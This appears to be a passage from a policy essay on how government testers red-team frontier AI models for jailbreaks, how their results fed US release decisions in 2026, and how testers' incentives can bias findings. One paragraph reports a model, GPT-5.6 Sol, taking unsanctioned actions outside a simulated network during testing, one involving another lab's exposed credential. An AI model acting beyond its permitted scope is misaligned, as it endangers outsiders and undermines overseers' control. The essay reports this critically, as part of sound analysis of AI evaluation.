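Computing power can also change the results. In its cyber tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI let the model use up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a narrow task, and 100 million on simulated networks. Performance was still improving at those limits, so the scores probably understate what a patient attacker could get from the model. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one standard AI chip for about 80 years. An agency of CAISI's size would struggle to match that without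 the developer's help.

Lastly, testers need their own government's permission to publish, and the developer's if their agreement requires it. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card links to a full report by METR, a private research organisation that also tested the model, but it gives UK AISI's jailbreak findings a single paragraph and no link to a full report. It is reasonable to keep some of this private, because a full description of a jailbreak is a set of instructions for using it. Testers should still be able to publish how many attacks succeeded, how long they took to find and whether the tester could confirm the repairs.

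### Why a repaired model is harder to check

An agency can scan its network for missing patches because software companies publish lists of known flaws. The scan won't find everything, as CISA's red team showed, but it's a starting point. Nobody has such a list for a model. People can phrase a forbidden request in endless ways, and a wording that fails today may work after the next update. A finding of no jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on who tested the model and for how long.

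Repairs to a model's safeguards are also usually less definite than changing a password. A classifier that has learned to block a request in one disguise may miss it in another, just as the detection rule missed the CISA team's other toolkits. ChatGPT Agent was an exception, because its flaws were partly ordinary software bugs.

Network owners may ignore a tester's report, but CISA can order a civilian agency to act. CAISI cannot order a developer to act, and no law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to follow its advice. The developer decides whether to repair a flaw, how thoroughly to repair it and whether to let the tester back in.

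A developer's incentive to fix a flaw also depends on who could be hurt. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered OpenAI's own customers, so the company had a strong reason to fix them in a day. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer. Stronger safeguards also have a drawback for the developer, because they block more legitimate work, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. A developer may still care a great deal about the hospital and about its own reputation, but its interests don't match the victim's as closely as an agency's do when the agency's own files are at risk.

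Testing itself can affect outsiders. OpenAI has described a UK AISI exercise in which GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to attack only a simulated network. The model had open internet access but no explicit instructions on permitted uses. It took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulation, one involving a login credential that another lab's agent had left in public. UK AISI identified the missing instructions as a possible cause. A human red team would have had rules of engagement, and an AI agent doing the same work needs them at least as much.

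### When testers check their own work

A tester who recommended a repair, rather than just reporting the flaw, may fail to notice what the repair leaves out. Suppose she advises a developer to train its classifier on five kinds of disguised request. When she retests it, she will naturally try those five first, and the classifier will probably catch them. If she did not think of a sixth kind when she gave the advice, she may well not think of it then either, and could honestly approve a safeguard with a large gap.

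The 2025 collaborations came close to this. OpenAI's engineers worked directly with UK AISI to understand and deal with specific problems, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical periods. Anthropic also says CAISI and UK AISI gave it useful views on what evidence it needed, how to monitor a released model and how to respond quickly to problems. If the same officials later judge whether Anthropic's evidence is good enough, they will be reviewing their own advice, even if they never worked on the classifier. Standards for testing bodies classify help with design as "consultancy".

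Some government experts have gone further and helped create safeguards. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, and the Department of Energy's laboratories worked with Anthropic on nuclear safeguards, combining the government's knowledge of the subject with the company's technical skills. Keeping nuclear experts away from this work would be foolish, because few people outside government know which questions are dangerous. But the people who helped create a safeguard should not be the only people to test it.

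Close cooperation has not obviously made UK AISI lenient. It had worked with OpenAI for more than a year when it broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. But as with CISA's reports of improvement, self-review is more of a problem when the tester reports good results. UK AISI had spent months helping OpenAI strengthen its biological safeguards when it judged that they had become much stronger, and OpenAI's account gives no success rates from before and after. A second team could have checked that judgement, but only if OpenAI had given it the same access.

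## How test results reached release decisions in the United States in 2026

A test can lead to a better safeguard without affecting whether, when or to whom a company releases its model. In June 2026 the US government influenced releases in two ways. Under Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government their most capable models early. On 12 June, the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Only the order sets out a testing procedure, and officials were still working out its details when they made their most important decisions of the summer.

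### What the order provides for

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, begins by requiring the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order. Section 3 also doesn't mention safeguards, although a bypassed safeguard set off the dispute over Fable 5.

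Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see its own result. It also can't sue under the order, because a closing clause rules out any right a company could enforce in court.

The next sentence of section 3 leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The sentence before it mentions both determining the threshold and designating a model as covered, so "such a determination" could refer to either.

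If the director only sets the threshold, somebody else must compare each model's score with it. The order doesn't specify who, and says only that developers approach "the Federal Government". CAISI could do the job. Comparing a score with a threshold leaves little room for judgement, so whoever ran the benchmark would in practice decide which models were covered. Small technical choices would matter a lot. GPT-5.5's scores were still rising when UK AISI's tests reached their computing limits, and a tester who set a lower limit might leave a dangerous model just under the threshold.

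If the director instead rules on each model, he can weigh the score as evidence or overrule it. Testing and deciding then stay separate if CAISI runs the benchmark, but not if the NSA does, because the NSA would have helped write the test, administered it and ruled on the result.

Ruling on individual models is the more plausible meaning. The order has already made three agencies responsible for determining the threshold, and it would be odd to give that task to one of them in the next sentence. "A determination" also sounds like something that happens more than once. The grammar slightly favours the threshold, since it is the object of "determine", and officials may have settled the matter differently in documents that the public cannot read.

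Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside organisations get the model, possibly weeks before the public does, so news reports are misleading when they describe it, as they often do, as 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model on Friday, give it to its partners on Monday and still be within the terms. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. UK AISI spent about three months repeatedly attacking the biological safeguards for GPT-5, so even the full 30 days would be tight for a thorough cycle of testing and repair.

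The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. An earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. A bank that gets such a model early can find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool, and it also gets a head start on other banks. The order does not specify how test results should affect the choice of partners or what happens if the developer and the government disagree.

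The order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, which include the Commerce Department's power to require export licences. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the order alongside the suspension of Anthropic's models, and consider how that suspension affects companies' compliance. Joining the review is voluntary, but a developer thinking of refusing will have the suspension in mind.

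### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which should turn the order's few paragraphs into a working procedure. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* did not report its contents either. The next day White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Three unnamed sources said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

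The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

Outsiders therefore know the framework mostly through what the order requires it to contain. It should have rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property while the government has a model, and a way to choose trusted partners. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the handling of GPT-5.6 in June and July is probably the best public guide to it.

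Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Semafor's unnamed sources said that the same three companies and Meta had not seen the details before the August meeting. Both reports could be true if the draft changed substantially after the companies commented. The White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three. Nvidia's staff also took part, and the discussion covered open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Testing before release is especially important for these models because a developer can't recall them once people have copied them.

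Semafor points out that companies outside the meeting could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to a process they had not seen. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA. The case for hiding the framework is much weaker. Axios notes that the order does not classify it, and the official answered only that the government was not "going to broadcast" unclassified things to everyone.

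The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any outcome. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists also argues for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Anyone judging the testers' independence would need to know who receives their results, whether the testers also recommend what to do, and who can overrule them. The White House could publish all of this information without revealing any test questions.

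### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Government testers had examined Fable 5 before the Commerce Department restricted it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff. Anthropic says none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Transformer reports that CAISI also seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and concludes that the evaluations had little influence on what happened.

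Anthropic received the government's letter at 5.21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. The company says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic then reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the decision. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

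An unnamed senior official gave a different reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problems with its release and had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. A company's conduct is reasonable to consider, because safeguards need constant upkeep and a developer that ignores warnings is unlikely to provide it. But no red team had measured Anthropic's conduct, and the company describes its conversations with the government very differently.

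*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) explains that the department acted under the Export Administration Regulations. The restrictions covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so under a law with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

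The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the President, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in on the government's first response, none of them from CAISI. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. Accounts of who influenced whom rest partly on unnamed sources and warrant some caution.

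The test reported by the Amazon researchers is therefore the only one known to have changed the outcome in June. The government's own tests apparently did not change it, and if Anthropic is right about the results, they supported the opposite outcome.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order. *US lifts block on Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (Ozkan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. An unnamed source in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* said more than 100 companies and institutions had access. The German broadcaster DW described the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, so it is unclear how broad the initial access was.

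Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it came back first. This order makes sense if officials mainly worried about who would use the models, because they knew who the partners were. It makes less sense as a response to the Amazon report, which was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

The remaining controls ended on 30 June. Lutnick's letter withdrawing them cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, according to *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. Diversion means that a controlled product reaches someone who should not have it. A jailbreak test can help estimate the damage such a person could do, but it can't show how likely they are to get the model. DW reports that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to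 cooperate with the government.

Anthropic reported that CAISI praised the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's result does not explain why Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June and safe enough on 30 June.

The result may still have helped by persuading officials that they had overreacted. In that case the new classifier was mainly a way to end the dispute, and the burden falls on customers whose harmless coding requests it now blocks. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, which suggests strong political support for a settlement whatever CAISI found. If CAISI was among the government testers who examined Fable 5 before its launch, it was also checking whether it had missed something the first time.

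### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Ozkan notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back. This release closely resembled the trusted-partner stage of the executive order, although the framework for that stage was not due for another five weeks. OpenAI made the model generally available in July, after CAISI had run more tests.

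Formally, OpenAI decided when to launch, and the evidence that it was waiting for approval comes mainly from an unnamed source cited by Axios. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to this decision too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone was waiting for its results. CAISI's extra tests may have been a real condition of the launch, or they may just have filled the time while senior officials made up their minds.

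The Commerce Department cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, although by Anthropic's account nobody had found a universal one at the time. GPT-5.6 went on general sale after UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. If the public jailbreak results had driven these decisions, GPT-5.6 should have been treated more strictly than Fable 5.

Officials may have had good reasons for treating the two companies differently. Anthropic's model may have been more dangerous once someone got past its safeguards, so even a narrow jailbreak would matter more. OpenAI had worked on the attacks that UK AISI reported, whereas the Fable 5 flaw that officials were dealing with was still open. Officials may also have seen classified results that differ considerably from the public ones. But willingness to cooperate may have mattered more than anything the testers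 measured. OpenAI had agreed to a limited launch, while the official quoted by Fox Business complained that Anthropic would not address the government's concerns.

OpenAI repaired the model's safeguards in response to UK AISI's findings, but there is no public evidence that the findings delayed the release. Outsiders cannot judge the effect of CAISI's findings because neither CAISI nor OpenAI has published the results of the extra tests.

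### Who gets to test first

In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished. This request is less certain than the June orders, because The Indian Express mentions it without identifying the officials involved. UK AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is consistent with such a request, but Anthropic could have had its own reasons to withhold the model.

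The request may follow from the executive order, which gives the government a period of access before release to "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as one, it has to wait. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government would qualify, and British officials did not answer its questions.

A delay of this kind can limit which results are available before a release, even though it doesn't determine whether the release goes ahead. If American testers use the full 30 days and the developer plans to launch a week later, UK AISI would have one week to test the model. It might well find a problem in that time, since it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work, but there probably wouldn't be time for several rounds of repair and retesting. American officials would also have finished their review before hearing from UK AISI, which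 is independent of the Commerce Department and whose findings feature heavily in developers' own system cards.

The US government has a fair argument for testing first, because American companies build these models and each additional copy is another chance for someone to steal one. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about the US review, which would concentrate sensitive details in federal systems that hackers might attack. The risk of theft is a reason to require secure facilities in both countries, but UK AISI could test at the same time as CAISI, under the same precautions, without delaying a launch.

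### GPT-6 Astra and later models

Much less is known about how government tests affected the release of GPT-6 Astra. Officials may have privately asked for changes or a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6.

CAISI could have cleared this up, but officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this instruction, relying on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. The administration finished the framework in August. In November the centre was still not publishing, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since the summer.

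Two sources familiar with its work told Transformer, though, that tests were continuing as before. The October guidance on escaped AI agents also draws on its experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September have agreed to hire outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can safely say only that OpenAI chose to release Astra and the government did not stop it.

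### Were the testers gatekeepers?

The table sets out the main release decisions. An asterisk marks what rests wholly or partly on unnamed sources.

| Decision | Who tested | Who advised | Who decided | Did a test change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | US government, UK AISI, private testers; Amazon researchers | Bessent, Wiles, Sacks and others* | Commerce Department | Amazon's did; the government's apparently did not* |
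| Lifting the restrictions, 26 and 30 June | CAISI | Bessent and Wiles* | Commerce Department | Unclear, since CAISI praised old and new safeguards alike |
| Releasing GPT-5.6, June and July | CAISI, UK AISI, private testers | Cairncross, Lutnick, Bessent | OpenAI, reportedly after a green light* | UK AISI's led to repairs; the effect of CAISI's is unknown |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI, private testers; any US government tests unpublished | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown |

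Someone might understandably call the testers gatekeepers. Congress has passed no licensing law, but two of the largest developers spent part of the summer negotiating with officials over who could use their products. Lutnick wrote of determining that safeguards were appropriate and of approving Fable 5, which is the language of a licensing authority. The order adds a formal review and a joint choice of partners. A company can decline both, but the government has already shown it can shut down a product on a Friday evening, so the company would be relying on the government's goodwill.

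However, Lutnick and senior White House officials controlled whether models could be released. CAISI did not issue the June letter, and no public document gives it the power to block or clear a release. The NSA's director may come closer to combining testing with control over releases once the order is fully in use, but a developer could still release a model he designated as "covered".

Other observers think officials largely ignored the testers. Sanger calls CAISI "a bit player" in the current debates in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026), and Transformer reaches much the same conclusion. They seem to be right about 12 June. The government had spent weeks helping to test Fable 5, but it restricted the model because of someone else's report, and then could not or would not give Anthropic its evidence in writing.

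This view explains the following weeks less well. Officials sent Fall into technical meetings, had CAISI test Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and had it run further tests on GPT-5.6 before the general launch. They may have wanted the results mainly to justify decisions they had already made, but bad results would have made it very hard to go ahead. If CAISI had broken the new classifier in an afternoon, Lutnick could hardly have lifted the controls the next morning, with Amazon's report still recent and his own department's testers on record against him.

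A bad test result could therefore probably have delayed a release, even though a good one had not protected Fable 5. This gave CAISI some influence in late June. It also meant that CAISI was testing the new safeguards while Anthropic, the Treasury Secretary and the President's chief of staff all wanted the dispute to end, and CAISI's own department needed a reason to end it.

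## How a say in the decision can bias a test

There is no evidence that the pressure to end the Fable 5 dispute changed what CAISI reported. But testers under that kind of pressure can get a convenient result without falsifying anything, because every test involves choices that an honest person could make either way.

### Five places where bias can enter

One of these choices is which tests to run. A tester who wants a model released can pick tests that it will probably pass. She might attack its safeguards only in English, or leave out tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Someone who wants to stop the release can pick a test that almost any model would fail. The demonstration that led to the export controls on Fable 5 may have been a test of this kind, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do what was demonstrated.

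Someone also has to decide when to stop testing. If a model has one serious flaw and a red team has a one-in-ten chance of finding it on any given day, the chance of missing it for five days running is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. Over 20 days it falls to about 12 per cent, and over the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows, to about 4 per cent. A tester who would be happy with a clean result can stop after five days and truthfully report that she found nothing. One who is afraid of missing something can carry on until she finds a flaw of some kind, which she nearly always will in a frontier model.

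The pass mark matters as much. If an attack gets past the safeguards in 7 of 100 attempts, the model passes when the limit is 10 and fails when the limit is 5. If nobody set the limit before the test, someone has to choose it knowing the result. Setting it early helps, but then the pressure shifts to how testers count successful attacks. They often have to decide whether a vague or incomplete answer to a forbidden request counts as a success, and a few such decisions could turn 12 successes into 9, enough for the model to pass when the limit is 10.

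A say in the decision can also bias how testers word their findings. A red team that has spent 40 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak could write that it found none in 40 hours, that the safeguards are robust, or that it cannot rule out a universal jailbreak. A minister who reads only the summary would probably release a model with "robust" safeguards and hesitate over one whose testers could not rule out a jailbreak, although the evidence is the same.

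Lastly, a cleared model needs retesting, because users discover new jailbreaks and developers change the safeguards. An office that recommended the release has a reason to delay retesting, since a new flaw might show that its advice was wrong. An office that had a model restricted has much the same reason not to retest it, and may never learn that its warning was false.

### Leniency and excess caution

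A tester with a say in the decision is likely to be too lenient if she has already backed the release in public, helped to negotiate it or promised a date. She then shares responsibility for the release, so she will tend to interpret unclear results in its favor.

A tester who advises on deployment may also be too cautious. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, journalists will ask who cleared it. But if a hospital gets a useful model three months late, its patients will probably never know what they missed, and nobody will ask who caused the delay. An adviser who expects blame for harm but not for delay has a strong reason to recommend waiting, whatever the tests show.

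The same office can face both pressures within weeks. On 12 June, an official who left Fable 5 on sale after the Amazon report would have risked blame for any attack that followed. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had to justify keeping a popular American product off the market. If those pressures affected anyone's judgement, they would have pushed it in opposite directions, even though the staff and rules had not changed.

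A tester with no say in the decision still would not be neutral. Red teamers build their reputations on the flaws they find, so they may exaggerate those flaws even when they have no part in a release. A role in the decision adds a personal stake in one particular answer.

### A worked example

An example can show how much damage each kind of bias does. Its numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The testers detect 90 per cent of the dangerous models and raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the safe ones.

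Unbiased testers warn about 90 of the 100 dangerous models and miss 10. They also warn about 90 of the 900 safe models and clear the other 810. That makes 180 warnings, half of them right, and 820 cleared models, of which 10, or about 1.2 per cent, are dangerous.

Now suppose that lenient testers drop half of their warnings at random. Of the 90 warnings they drop, 45 concern dangerous models and 45 concern safe ones. This raises the number of cleared models to 910 and the number of dangerous models among them from 10 to 55. About 6 per cent of cleared models are now dangerous, five times the earlier share.

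Overcautious testers might instead turn half of their 820 clearances into warnings. If they also choose at random, those 410 models include 5 dangerous and 405 safe ones. The testers now issue 590 warnings, of which 95, or about 16 per cent, are right.

| Testers | Warnings | Warnings that are right | Cleared models | Cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 180 | 50% | 820 | 1.2% |
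| Drop half of their warnings | 90 | 50% | 910 | 6.0% |
| Turn half of their clearances into warnings | 590 | 16% | 410 | 1.2% |

The overcautious testers let through only 5 dangerous models, compared with 10 for the unbiased testers and 55 for the lenient ones. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, this might justify many false warnings. But the overcautious testers warn about 495 of the 900 safe models, and officials who see that five warnings in six are false may start to ignore them all.

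Each bias makes either warnings or clearances less reliable, but not both. Warnings from the lenient testers are still right half the time, and only 1.2 per cent of the models cleared by the overcautious testers are still dangerous. A result therefore deserves more trust when it goes against the tester's interests. CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards would have been more convincing if the Commerce Department had wanted to keep the model off the market.

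The effect depends largely on which warnings the lenient testers drop. If they were good enough to drop only the 90 false alarms, 10 of the 910 cleared models would be dangerous, about 1.1 per cent, and the tests would be better than before. If they dropped the 90 correct warnings, perhaps because the most capable models are also the ones that companies and ministers most want to release, 100 of the 910 would be dangerous, or 11 per cent. The case for letting testers use their judgement depends on the share being closer to 1.1 per cent than to 11, and an outsider who sees only the final list of cleared models can't tell whether it is.

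### Why a decision-maker cannot just correct for the bias

A minister who knew that her testers dropped half their warnings could treat every cleared model as having a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous. That would be right on average, but she still couldn't tell the 55 dangerous models from the 855 safe ones. Economists have shown that biased testers who expect such a correction will also change what they report.

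The classic model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows something that a decision-maker doesn't. She can send him any message without effort or penalty, and he can't check it. He then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert will in effect divide the range of possible facts into blocks and report only which block contains the truth.

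In a simple version, a tester gives each AI model a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The minister never sees the score but wants restrictions that match it, so that a model scoring 70 gets restrictions of 70. The tester wants them ten points lighter. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the restrictions they want and the ones imposed, so a large miss is much worse than a small one.

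If the minister believed her reports, the tester would report 60 for a model that scored 70, because she wants the restrictions for a score of 60. If he learned to add ten to her reports, she would report 50 and get the same restrictions. She can lower her report by whatever he adds, so he has no reason to believe an exact score.

But the minister can believe a rough category. Suppose the tester reports "low" for scores up to 70 and "high" for scores above it. Low scores average 35 and high scores average 85, so he sets the restriction at 35 or 85. For a model that scores 70, the tester would like a restriction of 60, which is 25 points from both. She prefers 35 for scores below 70 and 85 for scores above it, so she never gains by naming the wrong category. But the minister now sets the same restriction for a harmless model that scores 5 and a worrying one that scores 65.

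A smaller bias allows more categories. In this version, each category has to be narrower than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of ten points, only two categories fit, and they are 70 and 30 points wide. With a bias of two points, five fit, with widths of 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 points. Once the bias reaches 25 points, the expert can't convey any information. Crawford and Sobel show more generally, under some further assumptions, that the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. They also show that before the expert learns the facts, she too would prefer the equilibrium with the most categories, so a biased tester is also worse off when nobody can believe her in detail.

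The theory has held up well since 1982. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem. Experiments also broadly support predictions from this kind of theory. In Chung and Harbaugh's recommendation game, an expert advises someone who can choose one of two options or neither. When people know that the expert favours one option, as a salesperson would if it paid a higher commission, they partly discount a recommendation for it and more often choose neither. In a release decision, the equivalent could be withholding a good model because nobody trusts the tester who cleared it.

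One way out is for the minister to let the tester decide, even though he knows she is biased. In the example, her restrictions would always be ten points too light. If he decides using only her two categories, his restrictions typically miss by more, about 18 points (the square root of the average squared error).

Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study decisions with many possible actions and many unknowns, which is a fair description of releasing a frontier model. In one equilibrium of their model, the decision-maker keeps his formal authority, but the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen. They explain that an expert with this much power has no need to deceive anyone, so the information isn't lost. This challenges the argument for separating testing from advising on deployment. But the result is efficient only in the economists' sense that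 nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A public that expected ministers to decide might reasonably object to the expert getting her way.

Cheap talk is also an extreme assumption for a red team. A tester can usually show the minister a recording of a successful attack, but it is much harder to prove that she looked hard and found nothing. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel to the model, in which misreporting makes the sender worse off. Detailed logs are an example, because faking hundreds of failed attacks takes effort and could end a tester's career. The cheap-talk problem is therefore probably worst for clean results and the advice that testers attach to them.

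The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model has no formal role in the decision, but caring about the outcome is enough to bias what she reports. A tester who only reports findings can still want a release to go ahead, so keeping her out of the meeting where ministers decide will help only if it makes her care less about what they decide. Developers similarly have to choose how much to tell a tester who will advise on their product.

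### Why subordinates report what their superiors expect

Sometimes a tester has no view about the release but wants to please her boss. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why even a well-meaning boss can end up with staff who agree with him. The boss rewards good work so that staff will work hard, but when he has no objective measure of good work, he has to judge it by his own opinion, which gives staff a reason to agree with him.

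The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, sets out the model. A boss wants to know some number. His employee can estimate it, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate becomes. The boss also has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can only compare her answer with his, so she has a reason to spend her time finding out what he thinks.

Suppose a tester's experiments suggest an attack would work 40 per cent of the time, and she hears that the head of her office expects about 10. He will judge her by how close she comes to his guess, so reporting 20 is safer for her than reporting 40. He sees a figure fairly close to his guess and becomes more confident, but the figure partly reflects that guess, so he has learned less than he would have from an honest report.

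Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to drop performance pay and accept less effort in return for more honesty. He also argues that the pressure to conform will probably lead to more centralised decisions. This makes sense, because a boss gains little from consulting people who repeat what he already thinks.

Most civil servants don't earn large bonuses, which should help government testers stay impartial. But testers still want promotions and interesting work, and their superiors usually control both. The testers' conclusions are also often hard to check. If officials restrict a model, nobody finds out how much harm it would have done, so superiors have only their own opinions to go by when they judge the testers' work.

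A post on Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to the theory. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide his opinion until his staff had finished, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. The post suggests they do this because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. If that is right, telling a manager about the problem won't solve it, because he benefits from the agreement.

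Hiding the boss's opinion from CAISI's testers would have been difficult in the Fable 5 dispute, because they could easily tell what the Commerce Department wanted.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the problem of yes-men is worst in government, because companies full of them lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while government offices can carry on. He is writing in a journal of the Austrian school of economics, which is generally hostile to state intervention, and he gives markets too much credit, since a company can be wrong for years before it fails. But he is right that no competitor will put a government tester out of business for being too agreeable. Her mistakes will be discovered only if other people test the same model or somebody uses it to do harm.

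### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These theories explain how bias could arise but not how large it is in practice. Some of the best evidence of its size comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator.

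Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to have an audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the regulator. They also advise the factory on how to pollute less. The factory chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Gujarat already had fairly strict safeguards: audit teams needed qualifications, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

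The safeguards didn't work. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Even before the experiment, the auditors, factories and regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality.

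The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to new rules. These factories could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

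Towards the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

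Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules than under the old, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. But some false reporting continued. For chimney particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings at the same group of factories.

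About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Part of the difference came from a few very high readings at factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

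The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the money had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

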